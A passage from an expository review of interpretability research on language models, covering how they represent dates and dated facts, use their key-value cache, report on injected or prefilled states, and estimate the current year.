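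Correcting the states helped less. A single correction reduced the error by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze. Correcting every step in Wall reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step but only 3.5% at the ninth, by which time it had grown considerably despite the corrections. The method cannot repair a prediction that describes a possible future other than the one that occurred, because such a state is valid in itself. Alrasheed and colleagues also had to calibrate the detector on correct predictions, because even these looked slightly unusual compared with real encoded states. This suggests that predicted states may carry a mark of their origin, although the researchers did not test whether a classifier could use it to identify them, and nothing suggests that the world model uses it.

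Other rollouts look plausible but fail because they hardly depend on the action. In a maze of identical corridors, turning left and turning right produce nearly the same images, so a model trained to predict images may give both futures nearly the same latent state. Zhou and Zhang tested whether the distance between two imagined futures reveals that they lead to different outcomes. In such a maze, five standard designs scored between 0.58 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Training that pushed apart futures with different outcomes raised the score to 0.86, and the agent succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best standard design. The training relied on outcome labels from the simulator, which a real-world robot would not have.

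### History bypass

In the door example, one number replaces the record of past readings. A model that can still read the record doesn't need the number. It could write "unknown" as its state at every step and still predict the door perfectly from the past readings. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, call this history bypass. It is a risk in many world models based on language models because they receive the full text of past observations and actions along with any summary. An accurate prediction from such a model is therefore not evidence that its summary is accurate.

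Their remedy, strict mediation, makes the latent state the only route from the past to the prediction. The model turns the history into a state, predicts the next state from that state and the action alone, then predicts the observation from the new state and the action. If two histories produce the same state but require different predictions, the model must get at least one of them wrong. A model that always predicts correctly must therefore have kept every distinction that matters for the next observation. RSSMs already have this structure. Gao and colleagues applied it to language models whose latent state is a text listing facts such as where an object is.

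Training is harder in this case because the model cannot pass gradients, the signals that normally adjust its weights, through discrete text. Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. For each history, the model writes several candidate states, several next states for each of those, and several observations for each next state. Each observation is rewarded for accuracy, and each state's reward is the average reward of what follows from it. Separate prompts for the three stages keep the history out of the later ones.

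They compared this strict model with a "leaky" one that writes a state but can also read the history, using the text-based games TextWorld and ScienceWorld. On the hardest TextWorld cases, the largest versions predicted observations about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.706 for the strict model and 0.693 for the leaky one. But the strict model's states matched the relevant facts better, scoring 0.531 against 0.425. This is good evidence that a model can predict well even when its written state omits facts needed for the prediction. The largest gain in state quality, 57% in ScienceWorld, is less clear evidence because the strict model also predicted observations twice as well there.

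The strict model's advantage grew in rollouts, where the leaky model loses the record it relied on. After nine steps in TextWorld, the states of a mid-sized strict model scored 0.210 and those of its leaky counterpart 0.106, so both had lost most of the relevant facts. Strict mediation alone was not enough. With a reward for accurate observations only, the strict model's nine-step prediction score was 0.408, no better than the leaky model's 0.433. It was 0.570 with the full training, which also rewarded states that were well formed, concise and consistent with the predicted observation.

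Under strict mediation, the model cannot recover a fact that it left out of its first summary. The state has to keep only what helps predict the next observation, so strict mediation does not make it a record of the past. A past event can drop out of the state once it no longer helps. A belief of 0.8 that the door is open preserves the effect of the sensor's reading, but not when the reading occurred or whether there was only one.

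## Recalling facts that held in a given year

Language models can often recall what was true in a particular year, so they must encode some information about dates. Researchers first looked for dates in the models' activations and later traced how a year in the prompt changes the answer.

### Dates in activations

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names and titles through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict a date from the activation at the last token. The dates were the years of death of 37,539 historical figures from the past 3,000 years, the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the publication dates of 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. On items not used to train them, the probes for the largest model reached an R² of 0.835 for people, 0.885 for works and 0.746 for headlines. Asking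 for the date in the prompt made little difference, so the activations contain this information even without such a request.

Gurnee and Tegmark warned that a model may not use a date that a probe can read from its activations. The model also may not represent dates as positions on a timeline. It could have a separate feature for each century and nothing that puts the centuries in order. A linear probe could still output dates in the right order by giving the eighteenth-century feature a weight of 1750 and the nineteenth-century feature a weight of 1850, but that order would come from the probe's weights.

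To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole centuries out of the probe's training. For each person, they measured error as the share of people whose predicted dates were closer to that person's true date than that person's own predicted date was. Chance would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out centuries raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. A probe that had memorised one number per century should have done worse, though features for periods that overlap the centuries could still explain the result.

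*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the death-year test with static word vectors, which record the words each word tends to appear with and do not change with context. Averaging the vectors for the words in a name gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Static vectors for people's Wikipedia entries reached 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same people. This comparison favors the entry vectors, because the model has to work out which person a name refers to. Even so, fixed associations between words are enough to produce most of the accuracy.

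A high R² also means less than it seems to, because 99.6% of the variation in year of death lies between centuries. Within a century, the correlation between predicted and true years was 0.14 or lower for everything Barenholtz tested, including Llama-2-7B. In a stricter holdout test, which removed a fifth of the people at a time by period, R² fell to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and below zero for the static vectors. Predictions from Llama-2-7B therefore generalized slightly better from one period to another than predictions from the static vectors.

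Barenholtz did not test works or headlines. The works span only 70 years, so sorting by century cannot explain their R² of 0.885, although the vocabulary of each decade might explain it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a general reason why dates can be read from models so well. How often two words for times occur together depends mainly on how far apart the times are, and models that learn these frequencies arrange historical times along a curved line.

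There is some evidence that models use their representations of dates to make predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model prompts stating that a work "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at various values, which changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. They also set the neuron to zero and listed the ten passages where the model's next-token prediction worsened most. The next token was part of a year in only two of these passages and continued a title in most of the others, so the neuron may matter more for predicting album names than dates.

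### Attention heads for time-specific facts

Knowing when someone died is different from knowing who held an office in 2004. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the components that questions of the second kind depend on. They analysed prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", and compared them with prompts about facts that do not change, such as the colour inside a fruit. A few attention heads appeared in almost all the circuits for dated facts and in none of the others. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads. They disabled these heads and measured the average probability of the correct answer:

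| Model | Heads disabled | Dated facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 29.7% to 25.6% | 61.8% to 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1 | 22.4% to 19.8% | 62.7% to 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% to 26.0% | 59.8% to 60.6% |

Without the heads, the models more often preferred an answer from the wrong year, such as an earlier president, while their general question answering hardly changed. The effect was modest. The models kept most of their ability to answer dated questions, so other components must also carry information about the year.

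The heads also responded, more weakly, to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they do not depend on digits alone. In one case, the researchers took a head's values from prompts that Llama-2 answered correctly and added them to a prompt where it had confused the year. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president of Russia in the year in question.

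*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) examines the MLPs instead. It identifies 31 features in Gemma 2 2B that respond to years in general. Reversing these features lowered the score for answers about 2020 from 0.908 to 0.381, while reversing 31 arbitrary features lowered it to 0.736. Supplying a year was much harder than disrupting one. When the question contained no year, amplifying about 40 features for 2020 raised the score only from 0.071 to 0.177, about half of what naming the year achieved.

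Some of the features tied to particular years respond to events, such as one in the seventh layer that responds to language about the coronavirus pandemic. The model may therefore represent 2020 partly through the topics people wrote about in 2020, which is consistent with Barenholtz's results.

### Two routes from the year to the answer

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced how information about the year moves through four models of 7 to 8 billion weights. In their example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but if the year is changed to 2020, it is Juventus. They took their questions from a dataset of changing facts that Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. Niwa and colleagues kept only subjects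 for which the model gave correct, different answers for at least two years.

To trace the year's influence, the researchers blocked attention to the year from one part of the prompt at a time, over nine adjacent layers. Blocking it from Ronaldo's name lowered the probability of the correct answer, mostly when done in the early to middle layers. Blocking it from the last token, "for", lowered the probability when done from the middle layers onward. Blocking it from "played" had little effect. The year seems to reach the answer by two routes, one through the subject's name and one directly to the last token.

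To find out how the year changes the model's representation of the subject, Niwa and colleagues copied the activation at the end of the name from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. This made Real Madrid more likely and Juventus less likely. When a subject had further answers from other years, the probabilities of those answers hardly changed, so the patch did not simply strengthen everything associated with the subject. The model computes this activation before it reaches "played for", so the activation cannot depend on which question about Ronaldo follows. It must carry information that could help answer several questions about him in 2010.

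A simpler explanation is that the year adds the same vector to every subject:

state of "Ronaldo" with 2010 ≈ state of "Ronaldo" with 2020 + shared year offset

Niwa and colleagues estimated the offset by averaging the difference between the 2010 and 2020 states over other subjects. They added it to the 2020 state and stopped every later position from attending to the year, so that the model could not get the year from elsewhere when answering. Under the same conditions, the true 2010 state recovered 24% to 38% of the difference between the two answers, depending on the model. The offset recovered at most 10%. It had about a quarter of the true state's effect in three models and no effect in the fourth. Most of the change is therefore specific to the subject, rather than a general "2010" added to "Ronaldo", although a general year signal could still combine with the subject in a more complex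 way.

The words after the name determine how the model uses this state. Changing "played for" to another relation altered which attention heads read from the name far more than changing the year did. Removing what the heads most sensitive to the relation read from the name changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts. Doing the same for similar heads chosen at random changed it in 8% to 12%.

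To test the direct route, the researchers took the information that attention carried from "2010" to the last token, subtracted what it carried from "2020", and added the difference to the 2020 run. This recovered up to 49% of the gap between the answers. When they froze the MLPs at the last token, almost none of the effect remained. The year information that arrives there makes one club more likely only after MLPs in the upper layers process it.

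The two routes work side by side. Niwa and colleagues blocked all attention to the year except by the subject, by the last token, or by both. They then measured how far each condition raised the correct answer above the answer for another year:

gain through the subject + gain through the last token ≈ gain with both

The sum was within 5% of the combined gain in three models and 7% below it in the fourth. The two routes together accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, so some of the effect passes through other positions. The subject route supplied 64% to 75% of the gain for questions about offices a person held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams, so the direct route matters more for a question like the one about Ronaldo.

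The balance may also depend on the format of the prompt. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) patched activations in chat models between prompts that differed only in the year. In Llama-2 and Mistral, patching the subject restored nearly all of the original answer's advantage. In chat versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, patching the subject restored about 1% or less, while patching the last token restored nearly all of it. Yet Niwa and colleagues found a clear subject route in models from both of these families. Elbadry and colleagues attribute the difference among their models to the extra tokens that some chat formats put before the answer, where information about the year can collect.

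Niwa and colleagues tested only English prompts that begin with the year. If the year came after "Ronaldo", the activation at the name could not reflect the year, and the model would have to select the club in some other way.

### A dated fact and a fact marked as past

These experiments show that a model can store several answers for the same subject and use a year to select one, but not that it places the years in order. The model could choose between Real Madrid and Juventus by treating "2010" and "2020" as unordered labels.

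A fact tied to 2010 is not thereby marked as over. Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and still did in 2017. To represent that he has left, a model needs to encode that the fact stopped being true, and that it did so before the present. (Which year a model takes as the present is a separate question, which *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examines.)

Models sometimes answer with an outdated fact even though they have also learned its replacement. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked four models who holds various positions, with and without a date. For 4% to 10% of the facts whose newer version a model could recall, it favoured the former holder without a date and the newer holder with one. Putting a date before the question brought back the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. Either the model had not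 represented the older fact as outdated, or it did not use that information when answering.

Representing that a fact can change is different from representing whether it has changed. Who is president of a country, for example, is a changeable fact from the first day of the term. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found in *MuLan* that, in six models, confidence and representations differed between facts that can change and facts that cannot.

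Elbadry and colleagues came closer to finding a representation that marks a fact as out of date. They trained probes that distinguished facts that had changed since the end of a model's training data from facts that had not, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.93. In a comparison where the probe scored 0.91, a baseline that used only how often the fact had changed before scored 0.71. But the model had presumably not read about these changes, so the probe cannot be detecting a record of them. It may be detecting something closer to a forecast, for example that a coach who had been in the job for years has probably left.

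The researchers also gave identical questions to pairs of models, about facts that changed after one model's training data ended but before the other's did. The probe for the earlier model nearly always gave the higher score. They take this as evidence that the signal depends on what each model knows. However, they trained each model's probe on different labels, which could account for some of the difference. They also did not test whether the models use the direction the probe reads. They removed a separate direction, which distinguished outdated answers from correct ones, and this changed none of 300 answers in Llama-2 and fewer than 10% in two other models.

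### When the model learned a fact

Recalling a fact from the weights differs from remembering an event one has witnessed. A model can learn where Ronaldo played in 2010 from an article written ten years later, just as a person can know the date of a battle fought before they were born.

The weights retain some trace of when the model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about real people, one set after another. They replaced the people's names with random strings so that earlier training gave no clues. A linear probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probe had not been trained on. The training order is unrelated to the dates of the events, so a person in the last set might have been born in the first century BC.

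Later training can also change the trace, so it doesn't reliably show when the model first encountered a set. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier set again, that set moved to the most recent end of the scale. Training on one set for 15 rounds instead of five also made it look more recent, so the signal mixes recency with the amount of exposure. After extra training, the model could report the stage at which it had learned a name, with about 80% accuracy on names left out of that extra training. For events earlier in the same conversation, the model can still attend to activations it computed at the time.

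## A language model's access to its own earlier states

Within a conversation, a language model has two records of what has already happened, the text and the activations it computed while processing that text. The two normally agree, because the same model computes the same activations whenever it processes the same text. To find out whether a model uses its earlier activations, researchers have to change them without changing the text.

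### The key-value cache

At every token, each attention layer computes two vectors from the current activation, a key and a value, and stores both. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes this store, the key-value cache, as separate from the learned weights. The cache grows with the conversation, while the weights stay fixed. A later token computes a third vector, the query, compares it with the stored keys and takes a weighted sum of the values:

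weight of position *i* ∝ exp(query · keyᵢ / √*d*)

attention output = sum over positions *i* of weightᵢ × valueᵢ

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and the weights add up to 1.

A stored value can hold much more than a word's identity. In the 30th layer, the value is computed from an activation that has already passed through 29 layers, so it may carry a conclusion about the sentence or a candidate for a later word. This is how the second line of a couplet can draw on a rhyme encoded at the line break. But a later token's 30th layer can't access what an earlier position computed in its 31st, and the last layer's output never enters the cache. If a model chose a word only in its last layer, the word itself would be the only record of that choice.

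*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows formally that later tokens do not alter earlier activations. Software can therefore delete the cache and rebuild it from the text, and the model will continue as before. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, calls the cache a form of working memory, though one that often holds activation states rather than inspectable facts.

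Information about a single fact can also spread through the cache. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) gives the example of a record that reads "*Duration* = 12 hours", followed by a new duration of 18 and an instruction to use the earlier unit. If software hides the old record's keys and values, the later ones remain and may contain the unit, because the model computed them while "hours" was visible. If software rebuilds the cache without the old record, the unit is lost. In a test of this kind, hiding the old value made all eight models favour the new one more strongly, but six of them stopped giving complete answers.

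### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered the activations of nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. The method, concept injection, adds a steering vector for a concept to these activations. To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for many other words.

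In the simplest test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But the injected vector was still active while the model answered, so success did not require access to an earlier state.

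Another experiment did test access to an earlier state. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then wrote the model's answer for it, using a random word such as "bread". Text inserted this way is called a prefill. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model typically replied that it was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread at the sentence, before the prefilled word, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and it sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

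Lindsey measured how often the model disowned the word across 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, Lindsey also injected the concept of a different word, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often, but only within a certain range of layers, with the largest effect slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting it about two thirds of the way through, at the layer where the model had detected injected thoughts most reliably, did not have this effect. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

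Injecting the concept after the prefill, when the model was asked whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect. The model therefore does not accept "bread" merely because something about bread is active when it answers. But this does not establish that the model consults a stored intention. Lindsey's earlier injection came while the model was reading the sentence, and may have changed what the sentence seemed to be about. If the model later checked "bread" against that altered reading, the word would fit even if the model had never stored a plan to say it. Lindsey allows for this, noting that a model could draw on any state between the raw text and a finished intention.

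### Asking after the injection has ended

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, put the injection and the question in separate turns of the conversation. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. While the model processed a first message and a fixed reply, they added the vector for one of nine concepts to layers 21 to 42. Then they removed the vector, kept the cache, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The transcript was the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

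At first there was almost no difference. The model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how the cache makes earlier states available and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-positive rate rose only to 0.8%. Accuracy, the average of the probabilities of a correct answer with and without an injection, rose from 50.1% to

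(39.9% + 99.2%) / 2 ≈ 69.6%

Control questions tested whether the injection simply made the model more likely to say yes. On questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans need oxygen, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed the probability by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, this change was larger than the change on the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be a change in how the model answers questions it is unsure about. Across 16 versions of the prompt, random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors.

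The model could also partly identify the concept. The researchers gave it the nine concepts in shuffled order, asked for the number of the injected one, and read its answer with the logit lens two layers before the end. The answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept with the explanatory document and 0.61 without it. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and 1.05 bits is about as much as narrowing nine equally likely options to four or five. Accuracy varied widely by concept. The model almost never identified bread. It chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but also 43% of the time on average over all nine.

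The explanation of the cache was not essential. The document worked even better, reaching 84% accuracy, when the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had retrained the model's weights. Asking a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", gave 68% accuracy with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely by raising the false-positive rate to 97%. The rise from 0.3% to 39.9% therefore applies to one model and one way of asking, although all three models that the researchers tested showed some sign of the injection.

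The vague question asks what is salient "right now", whereas the more precise one asks about the previous message. A model could therefore answer the vague question from a concept that is still active in the cache, without representing that it came from an earlier turn.

### Consulting a stored state or recomputing from the text

Experiments by Lindsey and by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that changing a model's stored activations can change its judgments about its own past. The model therefore can't have relied only on rereading the text and working out what it would have said, at least in the altered conversations they studied. In ordinary conversations, a model may still rely largely on the text, which often contains enough information.

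Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models do use such cues. They wrote passages that argued against a model's stable preferences, such as a preference for blockbuster games over indie games, and inserted them into its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these passages as not its own and never flagged text it had written. Whether models flagged a passage depended mainly on its style. In another test, the evaluation software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. A model can therefore correctly judge that a passage is not its own without consulting any earlier intention.

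A model can also appear to have access to its hidden states when it is only inferring them from the text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input did at least as well as the models. These classifiers are a reconstruction baseline, and since the models did not beat it, the results give no reason to think that the models accessed their own states.

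G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report the most direct test of whether a model consults its cache. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then to judge whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Between the explanation and the verdict, they replaced the cached keys and values of the user's message with those from a prompt that asked about haggis. The model then reported a prefill, although it had chosen the food itself. With suitable timing, the swap had this effect for all eight topics they tried, including sports and philosophers.

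Conversely, when an answer really did begin with a prefill about haggis, swapping in the cache from the haggis prompt made the model accept it. Across five topics, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap left the activations at the answer untouched, so the model must have compared the answer with what it had stored at the user's message.

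G. and Lindsey take the stored state to be an intention, and the model does usually settle on one topic before it starts to write. But the new cache came from a message that names haggis. After the swap, the model may simply have registered that the user asked about haggis and the answer was about something else. The experiment is good evidence that the model reads a stored state and much weaker evidence that this state is an intention. A swap between two runs of the *same* open question, in which the model had settled on different foods, would avoid the problem. (Such runs would need some hidden difference, since identical text gives identical activations.)

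A model that consults a stored state may also fail to recognise where it came from. Singh and colleagues told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with some concept, and injected nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway, and they could not distinguish prompting from injection even when the researchers offered both as possible answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying it, and then guess common words such as "apple". Such detection could explain why Qwen says yes, but Qwen can pick out the right concept from a shuffled list only if some of the concept's content survives in the cache.

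### What would count as remembering

Philosophers disagree about whether remembering needs a stored state. According to the causal theory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out in 1966, we remember an event only if our experience of it left a trace that helps to produce our present representation. Someone who has forgotten a party and reads about it in their diary knows what happened but does not remember it. According to the simulation theory, which Kourken Michaelian defends, remembering is a way of imagining one's own past that requires a reliable process but no trace of the particular event.

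For a language model, the event might be settling on a word, and the trace would be in the cache. Inferring from the transcript what it must have intended would be like a person learning about their past from a diary. This would not be remembering under the causal theory, but it might be under the simulation theory, because the same weights applied to the same text are an excellent guide to what the model computed earlier. The theories also differ on whether memory survives when the cache is rebuilt from the transcript. The rebuilt cache contains the same numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before, but under the causal theory it has lost its memory because those numbers no longer derive from the original computation.

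An injected concept would reveal the difference. The text contains no sign of the injection, so rebuilding the cache from the text would erase it, and Opus 4.1 should go back to disowning "bread".

The causal condition is more useful because experiments can test it, but it is too weak alone, because everything a transformer does with earlier text depends on the cache. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that sentiment analysis reads a model's hidden states, yet no one considers it introspection. A report should count as a memory of an earlier state only if it depends on the stored state, changes with its content and represents it as past. Qwen's reports meet the first condition and partly meet the second. Opus 4.1 also answers a question about the past, but the state it relies on may be an altered reading of the sentence.

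### An intention that never occurred

When Opus 4.1 accepts "bread" as its own word, its answer has some basis in its history, because a state related to bread existed before the word appeared. But Lindsey had put that state there, it did not produce the word, and the model never chose the word. If we take the answer at face value, the model represents as actual a past intention that never occurred. On the causal theory, this cannot be a memory of an intention, even though the model is reading a real trace. On the simulation theory, it can count as a mistake by a process that works well when nobody interferes.

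The model's answer may be weaker evidence than it appears. Lindsey counted the word as accepted even if the model claimed it and then backed away from its explanation, as it did in one example with "bread". The model may also have claimed the word only because it detected no mismatch between the word and what came before. A stronger test of status would check whether the supposed intention affects anything besides the model's account of it.

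A language model can report an earlier instruction without following it. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) found this in models that combine a key-value cache with a recurrent state, a running summary that the model updates at each token. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in French, then let it keep just one of the two stores. With the cache alone, it correctly named French as the requested language but replied to a greeting in English. With the recurrent state alone, it replied "Bonjour!"

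## Which year a language model takes to be the present

A language model can tell what came earlier in a conversation from the order of the tokens, but to tell whether an event in the outside world is past or future, it needs a date for the present. For example, whether the February 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina are past or future depends on when someone asks. A model's weights stop changing when its training ends, and people may use it for years afterward. If the prompt contains no date, the model can estimate the present only from its training text, which ends at a date called the training cutoff.

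### Two measures of the present

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this reference point in two ways. The first uses verb tense. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" treats 1960 as over. The researchers added up the probabilities of "was" and "were", compared them with the total for "is", "are" and "will", and repeated this for each year in a range:

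associative current year = first year for which *p*(past) < *p*(present or future)

The measure groups present and future together because English often uses the same form for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". It therefore shows where the past ends but not where the future begins.

The second measure, the declarative current year, is the average of the model's answers to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?"

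In 13 base models, which had completed only the first stage of training, the associative year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which picks the month whose text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. The associative year fell one or two years before the cutoff in eight of the models and after it in only one. This is likely because people write about a year in the present or future tense until it ends, and text about it in the past tense takes time to accumulate.

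The training data of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, supports this explanation. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples from the two stages of its pretraining. Judging by the counts alone, the present would be 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The associative years of the two models they tested rose similarly, from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024.

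Another test used sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and the same sentence with "is". The probability of both versions rose as the year approached the cutoff, then dropped sharply. This supports the location of the boundary, but the probability may have dropped in both tenses only because the training data contained little about later years.

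*Introducing talkie* describes talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights trained only on English text from before 1931. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes the developers' finding that the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of historical events after its cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. This shows where the model's knowledge ends, but not which year it takes to be the present.

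The declarative year settles much later in training. The base versions of OLMo 2 gave different years for different prompts. The smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned them a probability of only about 6%. Some of this spread may come from the prompts, since a model can continue "Write a story. Story: The year is" with the year of any fictional setting. Both models consistently answered 2023 after supervised finetuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example requests and answers.

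To find out why, the researchers finetuned the smaller model on altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the answer shifted with them. Finetuning seems to teach the model to give one answer, and the dates in the examples largely determine which one.

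### How the model arrives at each year

After finetuning, both measures fall within a year of the cutoff, which might suggest that they reflect the same representation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by intervening in OLMo2-7B. For the associative year, they looked for a single direction *d*, of length 1, in the activation at the last token of the year. They then replaced the part of the activation that lies along *d* with the corresponding part from a run on a different year:

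new activation = old activation + (*d* · other activation − *d* · old activation) × *d*

If *d* carries the relevant information, inserting its value for 2040 while the model processes "In 1960 there" should make the model prefer "will" or "is" to "was". The researchers found directions that worked in layers 4 to 22. Random directions gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the share in which both years called for the same tense anyway.

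In the early layers, the swap also worked with numbers taken from sums, such as the 1741 in "4 - 3 + 1741 is". It succeeded over 90% of the time in several of these layers, but much less often in later ones. The direction seems to encode any number that looks like a year at first, and to become specific to dates only in the later layers.

This experiment changes the year in the sentence, not the year the model takes to be the present. It does not locate a state that represents the present, and the model may work without one. Its weights could link 1960 to "was" and 2040 to "will" as they link a country to its capital, and the researchers compare the mechanism to factual recall. The associative current year would then be the year at which these links change from "was" to "will", rather than a date stored in the network.

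To study the declarative year, the researchers disabled the attention or MLP outputs at one token, five layers at a time, using four forms of prompt, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The tokens and layers that mattered varied with the form of prompt, and the first token often mattered most even when it had nothing to do with time. In the same test on the associative task, the year itself mattered in early layers and the final token in later ones. The two tasks therefore seem to use different pathways, although four forms of prompt are too few to rule out a common mechanism for the declarative year.

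### Attempts to move the present

If the model had one representation of the current year, changing it should change both measures. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried several ways of doing this in versions of OLMo2-1B. The simplest was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, containing "The current year is" followed by a target year. In a version finetuned with such prompts, the declarative year matched the target for 94.6% of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The associative year matched it for 1.7%, or about six years. The associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so the prompt may have had little to do with even those few matches.

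They also finetuned models on examples with shifted years, and directly edited a small part of the weights to change either the declarative year or the links between years and tenses. The table lists the resulting declarative year first and the associative year second.

| Target | System prompt | Year-shifted finetuning | Edit for declarative year | Edit for associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
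| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The researchers conclude that no method moves both years at once, but year-shifted finetuning came close, producing 2041 and 2040 for a target of 2041. However, across all years, this model's tense predictions fitted the target worse than a 50% probability for each tense would have, so the first year in which the past tense is no longer the more probable one may not mark a real boundary.

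Weight editing could move either the associative year or the declarative year, and moving one left the other almost unchanged. To move the associative year, the researchers trained the edit on phrases such as "In [year] she", using most of the years between the old present and the new one. This edit may have changed many separate links between years and tenses instead of moving a single reference point, which would explain why the declarative year barely moved.

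The figure of 1.7% comes from a small model, and results for larger ones vary widely. In Qwen3.5-27B, a system prompt set the declarative year correctly for every target and the associative year for 53.3% of them. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 100% and 1.1%. In Gemma3-4B, the declarative rate was lower than the associative rate, at 23.1% and 39.9%. A prompt can therefore move the associative year in some models, with no clear relation to their size. Either year can move without the other, which is still good evidence that the two are separate.

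### Events named without a year

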